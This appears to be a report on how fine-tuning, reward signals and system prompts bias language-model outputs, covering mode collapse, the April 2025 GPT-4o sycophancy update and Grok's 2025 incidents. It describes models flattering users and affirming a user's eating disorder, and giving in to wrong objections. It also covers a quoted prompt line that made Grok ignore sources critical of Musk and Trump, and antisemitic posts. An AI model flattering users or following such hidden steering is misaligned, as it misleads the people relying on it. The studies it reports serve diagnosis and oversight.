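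Base models don't reliably follow bare instructions, so the researchers gave them three worked examples first, and this difference in prompts could have affected the comparison. Jang and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which only the weights changed. They subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's to get the total change made by fine-tuning, then added different amounts of that change back to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the distance was 0.198 with none of the change, 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it. The average probability of the top answer rose from 59% to 85% and then 95%. For OLMo-2's first stage, the distance rose similarly, from 0.236 to 0.317 and then 0.410.

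Qwen2.5-Coder is a good control for whether longer training of any kind would have the same effect, because its developers trained the same base model on trillions more tokens without teaching it to follow instructions. Its distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203. This is strong evidence that instruction training causes much of the narrowing, at least in small models like these. But the OLMo-2 stages build on one another, so comparing them doesn't isolate what each kind of training would do alone.

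Models probably repeat the same answer partly because fine-tuning scores answers one at a time. If graders give portraits of female managers 8.0 points on average and portraits of male managers 7.9, a model that writes half of each averages 7.95, while a model that writes only about women averages 8.0. Training for the highest score favours the second model, even though the graders barely preferred its portraits. Providers usually limit this effect by penalising large departures from the model as it was before fine-tuning. Jang and colleagues suggest scoring groups of answers instead, so that variety could count towards the score.

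Graders' preferences may narrow the answers further. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that people who compare answers tend to prefer the more typical one even when both are equally correct. So even a training method that measured their preferences perfectly would push the model towards conventional text.

The same paper found that training on examples can leave a model with too little variety or too much, depending on the model and the data. It can also bring variety closer to the target, whether it started too low or too high. These results contradict the common view that fine-tuning always reduces variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) also found that the loss depends on how the model is trained. A reasoning model lost most of its variety during training on examples, and a related general assistant lost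 most of its variety during training on preferences. When the researchers applied automatic rewards directly to the base model, it typically kept 94% of its variety. Some developers are trying to preserve variety during training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of training methods, describes one called DivPO that keeps good but rare answers in the training data.

### Describing a split without following it

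GPT-4o can produce the right proportions when it writes all the outcomes or probabilities in one answer. When Jang and colleagues asked it for a list of 20 outcomes or for the probability of each option, the average distance from the right proportions fell to 0.03. Eight ways of asking for one outcome at a time all failed, with average distances from 0.43 to 0.52. These included telling the model about its earlier bias, showing it 20 correctly distributed examples and asking it to reason step by step. The researchers call this contrast the KNOWS/DOES split.

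In one reasoning method, the prompt told the model to think of a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if the number was below 0.7 and B otherwise. GPT-4o applied this rule correctly every time, but its "random" numbers all lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A.

The lists are less random than they look. For each target, GPT-4o wrote the 20 outcomes in almost the same order in every call, and its coin flips mostly alternated between heads and tails. When the researchers asked for a list of one outcome, the distance rose again to between 0.30 and 0.60. The model evidently builds a list with the right proportions rather than making 20 independent draws.

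In 2025, Zhang, Yu and colleagues had already proposed a method called verbalized sampling that relies on this ability. The prompt asks for several answers with their probabilities, and software can then draw one at random. For a portrait of a good manager, the model might list five possible managers, and the software would pick one to show the user. Asking for probabilities may not be essential, though. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling produced about as much variety as asking for all the answers at once without probabilities, and sometimes less.

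### Surveys of simulated people

Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents, a practice known as silicon sampling. They write short descriptions of imaginary people, called personas, ask the model to answer as each one, and count the answers. The method assumes that each answer is a draw from the range of opinions among people who fit the description.

Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o 100 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans, each with five answer options. They had it answer as 100 personas defined by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The average distance between the pooled answers and the real survey results was 0.46, meaning almost half of the simulated answers would have had to change to match. When they dropped the personas and asked once per question for the percentage of people choosing each option, the distance was 0.22.

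To see how much the answers varied, the researchers repeated each of 100 combinations of a persona and a question 50 times. GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57 of them. A persona with only six attributes fits many people who disagree with one another, and a single fixed answer leaves out that disagreement. Repetition would be reasonable if a persona were one person, since most people would give the same answer if asked again a minute later.

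Personas copied from the people who had actually answered each question gave a distance of 0.48, no better than before, so the choice of personas wasn't the problem. Raising the temperature to 1.5 hardly helped either. Changing the order of the options and the wording of the question from call to call reduced the distance to 0.36. It also brought the differences between Democratic and Republican personas closer to those in the real surveys, so the added variety wasn't just noise.

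One risk of asking for percentages is that the model may have learned some of Pew's published results from its training text. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages may be less accurate for populations missing from that text, and that nobody can check them where no real survey exists. Still, on the 25 questions where GPT-4o's percentages were least accurate, they were closer to the real results than the personas' answers were, with a distance of 0.34 compared with 0.49.

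### Newer models

| Model | Most common number from 1 to 100 | Share of calls | Different numbers in about 200 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |

Jang and colleagues repeated the number test on five other models. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, came much closer to random than GPT-4o but still fell noticeably short. In 200 truly random draws, about 87 different numbers would appear, and the most common would usually make up about 3% of the draws. GPT-5.4 also came fairly close to the 70/30 split, giving its most common answer 77% of the time. Newer models therefore differ, and the GPT-4o result shouldn't be generalized to every chatbot.

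In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found similar failures in Google's Gemini models and the open model families Qwen3 and OLMo-3. In one test, a Gemini model had to choose one of four computer servers to inspect for intruders. The prompt told it to give each server an equal chance so that an attacker couldn't predict the choice. With truly random inspections, an attacker would escape detection 75% of the time. An attacker who learned which server the model inspected least and targeted it would escape 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash, and 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

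Gu and colleagues also found evidence that fine-tuning makes models favour one answer more strongly. When they asked for a random digit from 0 to 9 and read the probabilities directly, the base version of OLMo-3 gave each digit between 6% and 14%, while the fine-tuned version gave one digit 69%. They suggest that favourites such as 7 and 42 come from the training text, where these numbers are common. If so, base training may determine which answer is most likely, and fine-tuning may then make that answer much more likely.

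Sometimes the favourite answer depended on its position in the list instead. From the list "left, right, up, down, fire", the model mostly picked "up", but when the researchers moved "up" and "down" to the front, it mostly picked "left" and "right". Raising Qwen3's temperature to as high as 10 didn't produce the right distribution, and many answers no longer had the required format.

The models did much better when the randomness came from outside. When Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt, Qwen3 models with at least four billion weights could use it to choose evenly among the options. Letting Gemini run code was less reliable, because the code environment apparently started its random-number generator from the same point each time. Results improved when the prompt told the model to use the current time as the starting point and the model did so.

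### Samples that drift towards an ideal

A model's choices may also differ from the average in a consistent direction. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Theory of LLM Sampling* that these choices move towards whatever the model's input or training presents as good. To test this without interference from the training text, they invented a hobby called "glubbing". They gave GPT-4 the number of hours each of a hundred people spent glubbing, which averaged 45, and a grade for each person from A+ to D-. They then asked the model to pick a sample number of hours.

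The model's picks averaged 46.7 hours when the best grades went to people with the most hours, 44.95 when they went to people in the middle, and 36.5 when they went to people with the fewest. The model reported an average of about 45 whenever the researchers asked for one, so it had not misread the numbers. Its picks drifted less than 2 hours above that average but more than 8 below it. The grades may also have worked as a hint, since someone who sees them could reasonably assume that the request is for a good example.

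Sivaprasad and colleagues then asked GPT-4 about 500 real quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day, using separate prompts for the average, the ideal and a plain figure. In 304 of the 444 usable cases (68%), the plain figure was on the ideal side of the average, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In a medical version, GPT-4 estimated recovery times from lists of symptoms, and 26 of 35 estimates leaned towards its own ideal, usually a shorter recovery.

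Fine-tuning seems to strengthen this drift without creating it. The plain figure was on the ideal side in 61% of cases for the base Llama-3-8B and 72% for the fine-tuned version. For the larger Llama-3-70B, the shares were 73% and 78%.

Drift and repetition are separate problems, so a test for one can miss the other. The statistical test in the glubbing experiment mainly detects a shift in the middle of the distribution, so a model that answered 45 every time could pass it.

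### From numbers to people and opinions

Choosing numbers is an artificial task, and some of these results don't carry over to ordinary writing. The gap of 14.75 was measured with one prompt and one model. A user who asks for a portrait of a manager doesn't state what share of managers should be women, so the model has no instruction about proportions to follow. The contrast between describing proportions and producing them is also weaker outside the laboratory. In the 70/30 test the model only has to repeat the proportions in the prompt, but for real opinions it has to supply them from its training, and the distance rises from 0.03 to 0.22.

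The simulated surveys show that the repetition itself does carry over to multiple-choice questions about opinions. With open-ended questions, the amount of repetition depends heavily on the model. Jang and colleagues asked four small models, 200 times each, to name the city where a respondent lives. Qwen3-8B's answers varied about as much as if it had chosen between two cities and picked one of them seven times out of eight. Llama-3.1-8B's varied as much as if it had chosen evenly among 28.

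Stories seem to keep some variety too. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored the full 0.54 on the five targets, yet not all the protagonists in the stories it wrote for Che and colleagues were women, although some occupations may have had only one gender. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse, and the nurse was a woman by default. Even after a fixed opening that mentioned "his partner", the model sometimes made the nurse female. This resembles the favourite numbers, but without a comparison with the base model, it doesn't show that fine-tuning caused it.

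### Whether randomness causes the bias

In these experiments, the bias is already in the model's probabilities, and the random draw works as it should. Changing the temperature within the permitted range barely affects the bias, but adding or removing the weight changes made by fine-tuning affects it a great deal. Changing one layer at a time therefore identifies the weights as the source.

Randomness can give one user a manager named Sarah and another a manager named James, but nearly everyone will get Sarah only if the distribution strongly favours her name. More randomness in the right place would then reduce the bias. In LLaDA, by contrast, the sampler itself produced the bias towards male managers.

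An operator that wants half the managers in its training materials to be women therefore shouldn't rely on a prompt that asks the model to choose at random. It is safer to have ordinary software pick each manager's sex at random and put the result in the prompt, although the operator would then have to check that the model doesn't draw attention to the manager's sex.

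## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

Fine-tuning can also change how a model treats its users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it praised them and agreed with them far more than before. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model flatters its users or affirms their beliefs even when they are wrong. The natural reference for judging this change is the previous version of the same model.

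Some of the replies were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT wrote. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained itself twice.

### What changed in training

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published on 2 May, gave details of the training and testing.

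After training on example answers, the model goes through reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score its answers and training makes high-scoring ones more probable. The signals cover things like whether an answer is correct and safe and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight, so changing the weights can alter the model's behaviour even if the signals stay the same.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the combination weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy until then, and that the clicks probably favoured agreeable answers. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it made it worse in general.

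OpenAI called this an early assessment. Neither account reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal is a plausible but unproven cause.

### Why the tests missed it

Before the release, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. None of the tests that could have stopped the launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time.

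Some of the expert testers, who spend hours talking to each new model, worried about a change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off, but none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI went with the good test results over these impressions and launched the update. A week later, it called that the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied on thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, which all reflect whether users are pleased. The update had just trained the model on thumbs-up clicks, and a model that had learned to please users this way would do well on the test.

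### A patch in the system prompt

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behavior. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI first treated this bias, which came from training, by adding an instruction to the prompt to counter it and leaving the weights unchanged. This is fast, but it only helps where the instruction is present and the model follows it. OpenAI gave no figure for how much flattery remained after the patch on Sunday night, and it later replaced the weights.

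MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* pointed to a change in the system prompt that outside observers thought might have caused the flattery, whereas OpenAI mentioned the prompt only as a remedy. The success of the prompt patch doesn't show whether the earlier change caused the flattery, because an instruction against flattery could reduce it whatever its cause. A proper test would run the new weights with the old system prompt and the old weights with the new one.

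### How a slight preference becomes a strong lean

Suppose a user writes, "I think a good manager never apologises. Describe one." One answer agrees and another politely disagrees. Of every 100 people who compare the two, 55 choose the one that agrees.

A separate program, the reward model, learns to predict such choices by giving each answer a score. In the usual version, the probability that people choose answer A over answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

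P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

To predict 55%, the agreeing answer needs a score 0.20 higher than the other, the natural logarithm of 55/45.

The last step is optimisation. The training raises the model's average score, subject to the usual penalty for large departures from the earlier model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this process, in which the new probability of an answer y is proportional to the old one multiplied by an exponential of its score:

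p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) × e^(β r(y))

The number β is the weight that training puts on a high score relative to the penalty. In the example, training multiplies the odds of agreement by (55/45)^β.

| Strength β | Agreeing answers, if 50% before | Agreeing answers, if 10% before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 12% |
| 5 | 73% | 23% |
| 10 | 88% | 45% |
| 20 | 98% | 86% |

At a strength of 10, a preference of 55 to 45 turns an even split into 88% agreement. The table assumes that all agreeing answers get the same score, and real training only approximates the formula. But it shows why even a slight preference for flattery can make a model flattering.

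The same arithmetic shows how changing the signals' weights could make a model favor agreement. Suppose OpenAI's main signal scored agreeing answers 0.10 lower than disagreeing ones, and the thumbs signal scored them 0.20 higher. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI published none. If the main signal had 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal 20%, agreeing answers would score 0.04 lower overall. With weights of 60% and 40%, they would score 0.02 higher. At a strength of 10, an even split between agreeing and disagreeing answers would become 40% agreement with the first weights and 55% with the second.

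Reward models don't always favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Preference training can therefore make a model less sycophantic if the people comparing answers value corrections.

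Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answer, because people may reward a reply that repeats their own mistake. If they are right, thumbs-up clicks are a particularly risky signal, since they come from the person the model is flattering.

### Was the flattery already in the base model?

A competing explanation is that the tendency to flatter comes from the pretraining text, which has many examples of people agreeing with and deferring to one another, and that fine-tuning only exposes it.

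Gupta, Zhang and colleagues compared base and fine-tuned versions of five small models in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (July 2026). They used multiple-choice questions with seven kinds of misleading cue, such as "I think the answer is C", an irrelevant argument, or worked examples with wrong answers. They counted a flip when a model answered correctly without the cue but gave the suggested wrong answer with it.

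The base version of Llama-3.1-8B flipped 11 times and the fine-tuned version about 5,950 times. In three other families, the base model flipped between 1% and 4% as often as the fine-tuned one, but in Qwen2.5 it flipped about one and a half times as often as the fine-tuned one. Qwen2.5's developers had used earlier fine-tuned models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it, which may be the reason, but Gupta and colleagues couldn't test this.

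Raw counts can mislead because a model that can answer fewer questions correctly has fewer chances to flip. Among the questions OLMo-2 could answer correctly, the flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after training on example answers, before any preference training.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the stages but found much more sycophancy in base models. They ran three tests on each released stage of three open models. The first measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user argued against it. The second measured agreement with a user's stated opinions, where 50% would be neutral. The third tested for flattery and evasion in personal advice.

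| Test | Model | Base | After example answers | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Abandons correct answers | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Abandons correct answers | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agrees with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
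| Agrees with opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Agrees with opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Flatters in advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Flatters in advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Flatters in advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. OLMo 3's agreement with opinions rose most afterwards, during training with automatic rewards. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy. But they acknowledge that many of the example answers were written by commercial models that had themselves been through preference training. Training on those answers may have passed on some of the raters' preference for agreement.

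Preference training can nevertheless create a tendency to agree with users. In a controlled experiment, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*) asked OLMo 3 a thousand factual questions and objected to its correct answers in 11 ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards.

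About half of OLMo 3's preference data consists of pairs in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the answer labeled better and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the answer labeled worse. When Blank and colleagues retrained OLMo 3 on such pairs alone, it gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, the rate was 0.6%.

The pairs contain no obvious examples of a model giving in to a user. But Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and OLMo 3 apparently picked up this difference from thousands of harmless-looking answers, without needing human raters who preferred flattery. The result depends on the data. Tülu 3's own preference training slightly reduced its tendency to give in, while retraining it on pairs from the two Qwen models more than doubled that tendency.

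### Two behaviours under one name

The studies have conflicting results partly because they measure different things. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separately tested how 13 versions of small open models respond to a claim that comes with the question and to an objection that comes after the answer.

They also distinguished how much a claim reduces a model's lead from how large that lead was to begin with. The lead is the gap between the logits of the model's own answer and the suggested one. If the lead is 3 and the claim reduces it by 2, the answer stays the same. A base model with a lead of 1 changes its answer after a reduction of only 1.5. Fine-tuning made the leads much larger, so a fine-tuned model may change its answer less often even when the claim reduces its lead by more.

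Claims in the question influenced every base model's answers, and a professor's claim had more influence than one from a stranger who is usually wrong. The ranking of such sources by influence stayed almost the same after fine-tuning. This partly supports the pretraining explanation, but the sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of the professor's statement, so much of the apparent deference is a tendency to repeat a letter that has already appeared.

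The result was different when the user objected after the answer. In response to "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers. Every fine-tuned model gave in more often than its base model, including when it had been nearly certain. The base models Yang and colleagues tested may have given in so often because the objections in that test also made claims, in the form of arguments and citations.

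Yao and colleagues found that fine-tuned models often changed their answers less than base models when the claim came with the question, while Gupta and colleagues found the reverse for most of the same model families. The two teams worded their prompts differently, but neither has shown that this explains their conflicting results.

Evidence from inside the models suggests that fine-tuning strengthens an existing tendency. *Tracing mechanisms* located parts of Llama-3.1-8B that contribute to agreement with the user.

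The ten strongest early ones have more than twice as much effect in the fine-tuned version as in the base model, according to *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026).

ChatGPT suddenly began flattering people much more in one week of April 2025. Pretraining hardly explains this increase, though it may explain why GPT-4o could flatter people at all. Each GPT-4o update involved new fine-tuning, and OpenAI attributed the increase to the rewards in that training.

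### Stereotypes and political views

Social stereotypes fit the pretraining explanation better. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that more than 780 saved versions of open models assigned to paired sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent.

In a small OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes appeared within about the first 7% of pretraining and then stayed fairly stable, even through fine-tuning. It was stronger for pairs of words that appeared together more often in the training text. Fine-tuning had small, inconsistent effects. Stereotypes about professions became 14% stronger in OLMo 2 but 9% weaker in Llama 3.2. However, the test measures the probability of prewritten sentences, and an assistant may have learned not to write a sentence to which it still assigns a high probability.

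Bias in decisions about people can follow a different pattern. In a hiring test on a single model, OLMo 3, *Monocultural Biases* (2026) found that age bias became significantly worse during training on example answers and hardly changed in later stages.

For political views, the two explanations are harder to separate. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) classified samples of the training text of three open models. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by about 1.8 to 1 in OLMo 3's main pretraining data and 6.3 to 1 in its example answers. The base model already leaned the same way as the final one on policy questions, and fine-tuning mostly made its positions more consistent.

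The positions in the data and in the model's answers correlated at about 0.9 across eight policy issues. But the pretraining and fine-tuning data lean in the same direction, so the correlation can't show which of them is responsible. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (Haller, Vamvas and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning can also reverse a political bias. The study put real people's survey answers in the prompt so that base models could handle the task.

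### What OpenAI promised, and how models score

After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It committed to blocking a launch over problems with personality or honesty even when user trials look good, and to giving more weight to expert testers. It also planned trials with volunteers before some releases, and promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI had said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let them choose between several default personalities.

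Recent open models still score high on sycophancy. The final versions that Yang and colleagues tested, from 2024 and 2025, agreed with the user's opinion in 92% to 94% of cases and abandoned correct answers in 43% to 68%. Among the ten released models that Blank and colleagues compared, the larger and more capable ones often gave in more. These figures don't carry over to the big commercial chatbots, which are trained differently and can score differently in the API and the chat interface.

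## Grok's 2025 incidents and xAI's explanations

When ChatGPT began flattering its users in April 2025, OpenAI edited the system prompt to limit the damage. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said the trouble with its chatbot, Grok, started in the prompt. Grok has its own app and website, and it also replies publicly on X, the social network Musk owns, when anyone mentions @grok under a post. xAI now calls itself SpaceXSI (SpaceXSI, *Terms of Service*, 2026), but it used the name xAI throughout 2025.

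Because the replies are public, users noticed each change within hours and could compare what they saw.

| Date in 2025 | What Grok did | Cause according to xAI | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Left Musk and Donald Trump out of answers about misinformation | A line that an employee added to the system prompt | The line itself |
| 14 May | Raised "white genocide" under unrelated posts | An unauthorised edit to the prompt of the bot on X | The replies, but not the edited prompt |
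| 8 July | Posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler | Old instructions that a code update brought back | The posts, but not the instructions |
| July | Searched for Musk's opinions before answering | The model's reasoning about who made it | The search log and the prompt |

### February: an instruction to ignore sources

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025, and some of its answers embarrassed the company. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), it put Trump first when users asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, and it called Musk the biggest source of misinformation. xAI stopped the death penalty answers with a new line in the prompt and promised a permanent fix once it had found the cause.

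A few days later, users found another new line in the prompt: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Grok 3 could search the web and X before answering, so this instruction could change its answer even if the weights and search results stayed the same. TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions of Trump* (2025) describes one successful attempt to reproduce the behaviour. By the morning of Sunday 23 February, Grok was mentioning Trump again.

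Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed the instruction. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" and had made the change without asking anyone. Babuschkin said that xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out, and that "Elon was not involved at any point".

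Outsiders could check more about this incident than about any later one. They could read the instruction, see a matching effect in Grok's answers, and see that effect disappear after the line was removed. They had only xAI's word for the employee's identity and motives. Babuschkin presented the episode as proof that open prompts work, although The Decoder points out that the same prompt instructed Grok never to display the prompt. Babuschkin said this rule was meant to keep the prompt from appearing by accident in ordinary answers.

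In April, The Decoder asked again who spread the most misinformation on X. Both Grok 2 and Grok 3 now said this was hard to determine, even when the site reworded the question. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI said the prompt had not changed, so the site suspected fine-tuning or some adjustment of the output probabilities. The pages Grok retrieved could also have changed in those seven weeks, and nobody outside xAI could tell which explanation was right. When someone asked xAI to be more open about controls other than the prompt, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

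### May: South Africa in answers about baseball

On 14 May, the Grok bot on X began adding remarks about South Africa to replies on other subjects. When a baseball podcast's account asked for the statistics of Baltimore Orioles player Gunnar Henderson, Grok gave a figure, then wrote about the song "Kill the Boer" and attacks on white farmers. Other users got the same digression after asking about HBO's name changes, a wrestling match or a picture of a dog.

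"White genocide" is a far-right conspiracy theory that there is a campaign to kill white South Africans. Grok's replies did not always endorse it. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* quotes the baseball reply at length. In it, Grok called the claims debated and added that, according to official data, farm murders are part of wider crime. Compared with the same bot a day earlier, the bias was mostly in the choice of subject.

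Before xAI explained the behavior, 404 Media asked two computer scientists what they thought had caused it. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta thought someone had put text about South Africa in front of every user's message. He argued that changing the weights would take much longer and would affect only relevant questions. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the system prompt, but said a bad round of fine-tuning could have taught the model to apply a new pattern everywhere.

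The point about relevance is the weaker half of Guzdial's argument, because a change inside a model can also make it bring up one subject regardless of the question. In 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude in which it had amplified the model's internal representation of the Golden Gate Bridge. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes how that version recommended spending ten dollars on driving across the bridge. Speed is better evidence that the prompt was responsible, because Grok's replies about South Africa started and stopped within a day, while OpenAI had needed about 24 hours just to restore the previous GPT-4o.

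xAI's statement, late on Thursday, agreed with the guess. At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May, it said, someone had modified the prompt of the Grok bot on X without authorisation. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke the company's policies. xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It also promised checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, since the editor had got around the existing review, and a team to watch Grok's answers day and night.

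The statement did not say who edited the prompt. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* notes that xAI also did not explain how someone could make such a change unnoticed. When the prompts appeared on GitHub, heise online found mostly technical instructions and no trace of political steering. Outsiders thus have good reason to accept that the prompt was the source, but they have never been able to run the edited version.

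On 15 May, Grok questioned whether the Nazis had killed six million Jews, saying that numbers can be manipulated for political purposes. DeepLearning.AI's *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that xAI blamed this on the same edit. The text of the edit is missing, but The Decoder suggests that it may have told Grok to distrust "mainstream narratives" in general, and that the model applied this to the Holocaust. The only source for that wording is Grok. The ordinary prompt might also have contributed, because the version xAI published that week described Grok as "extremely skeptical", according to *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*.

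### July: instructions missing from the published prompts

Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI changed the published prompt. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July the bot posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted some of the posts and stopped the bot from replying that evening.

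xAI blamed the posts on an update at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, not on the new line, which had seemed the likely cause. In a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, xAI said the update affected "an upstream code path", meaning software that runs before the model does. The update brought back instructions that xAI had retired, and it stayed live for 16 hours. The company stressed that the fault was independent of the language model itself.

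xAI held three of the old instructions responsible:

- One began "You tell it like it is" and continued "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Another was "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response."
- The last began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging" and told Grok not to repeat information already in the post.

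None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler. They could have this effect because the bot's input on X includes the conversation it is joining. If the thread is full of hate speech, an instruction to reflect its tone amounts to an instruction to write more hate speech. According to xAI, the lines led Grok to reinforce leanings users had already shown in a thread and to prioritize an engaging reply over its "core values". Musk had given a shorter explanation on 9 July, when he called the bot "too compliant to user prompts".

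xAI says it ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the lines. An ablation removes one part of a system to see what changes, so this was the right kind of test for the source of a bias. However, the company's statement gives no rates, number of runs or examples, so outsiders can't check its conclusion. The lines' exact wording is also uncertain, since the statement later refers to an instruction to "follow the tone and context", a phrase that isn't in its list.

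Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, looked for the instructions in the prompts xAI had published. His *14 posts tagged “grok”* reports that the line about offending people appears nowhere in their history. xAI was updating the files by hand, and Willison urged it to publish each new prompt automatically. He had first suspected two lines from the published prompt, including the one about politically incorrect claims. If xAI's account is right, those were the wrong lines, and a careful reader of the published files would have made the same mistake two months after xAI promised openness.

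Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, had suggested before xAI's statement that the bot was already running an early version of Grok 4, which xAI launched on 9 July. The statement contradicts her, but nobody outside the company could see which model was answering on X on the day of the incident. In Value The Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, Ringer says that a proper repair would probably mean retraining the model, and that filters and prompt edits would only be "Band-Aids".

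Ian Bicking, quoted by Willison, thought it credulous to blame a prompt at all, because a small change to the prompt doesn't push other companies' models into Nazism. His objection is compatible with xAI's explanation. The old instructions may explain why the posts began that night, and the model's weights may explain why a request to be engaging could produce such extreme posts. Giving the three lines and the same threads to several companies' models would help measure how much the instructions and the weights each contributed.

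User manipulation also explains only some of the posts. Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. The historian Angus Johnston rejected manipulation as a full explanation, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*.

### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

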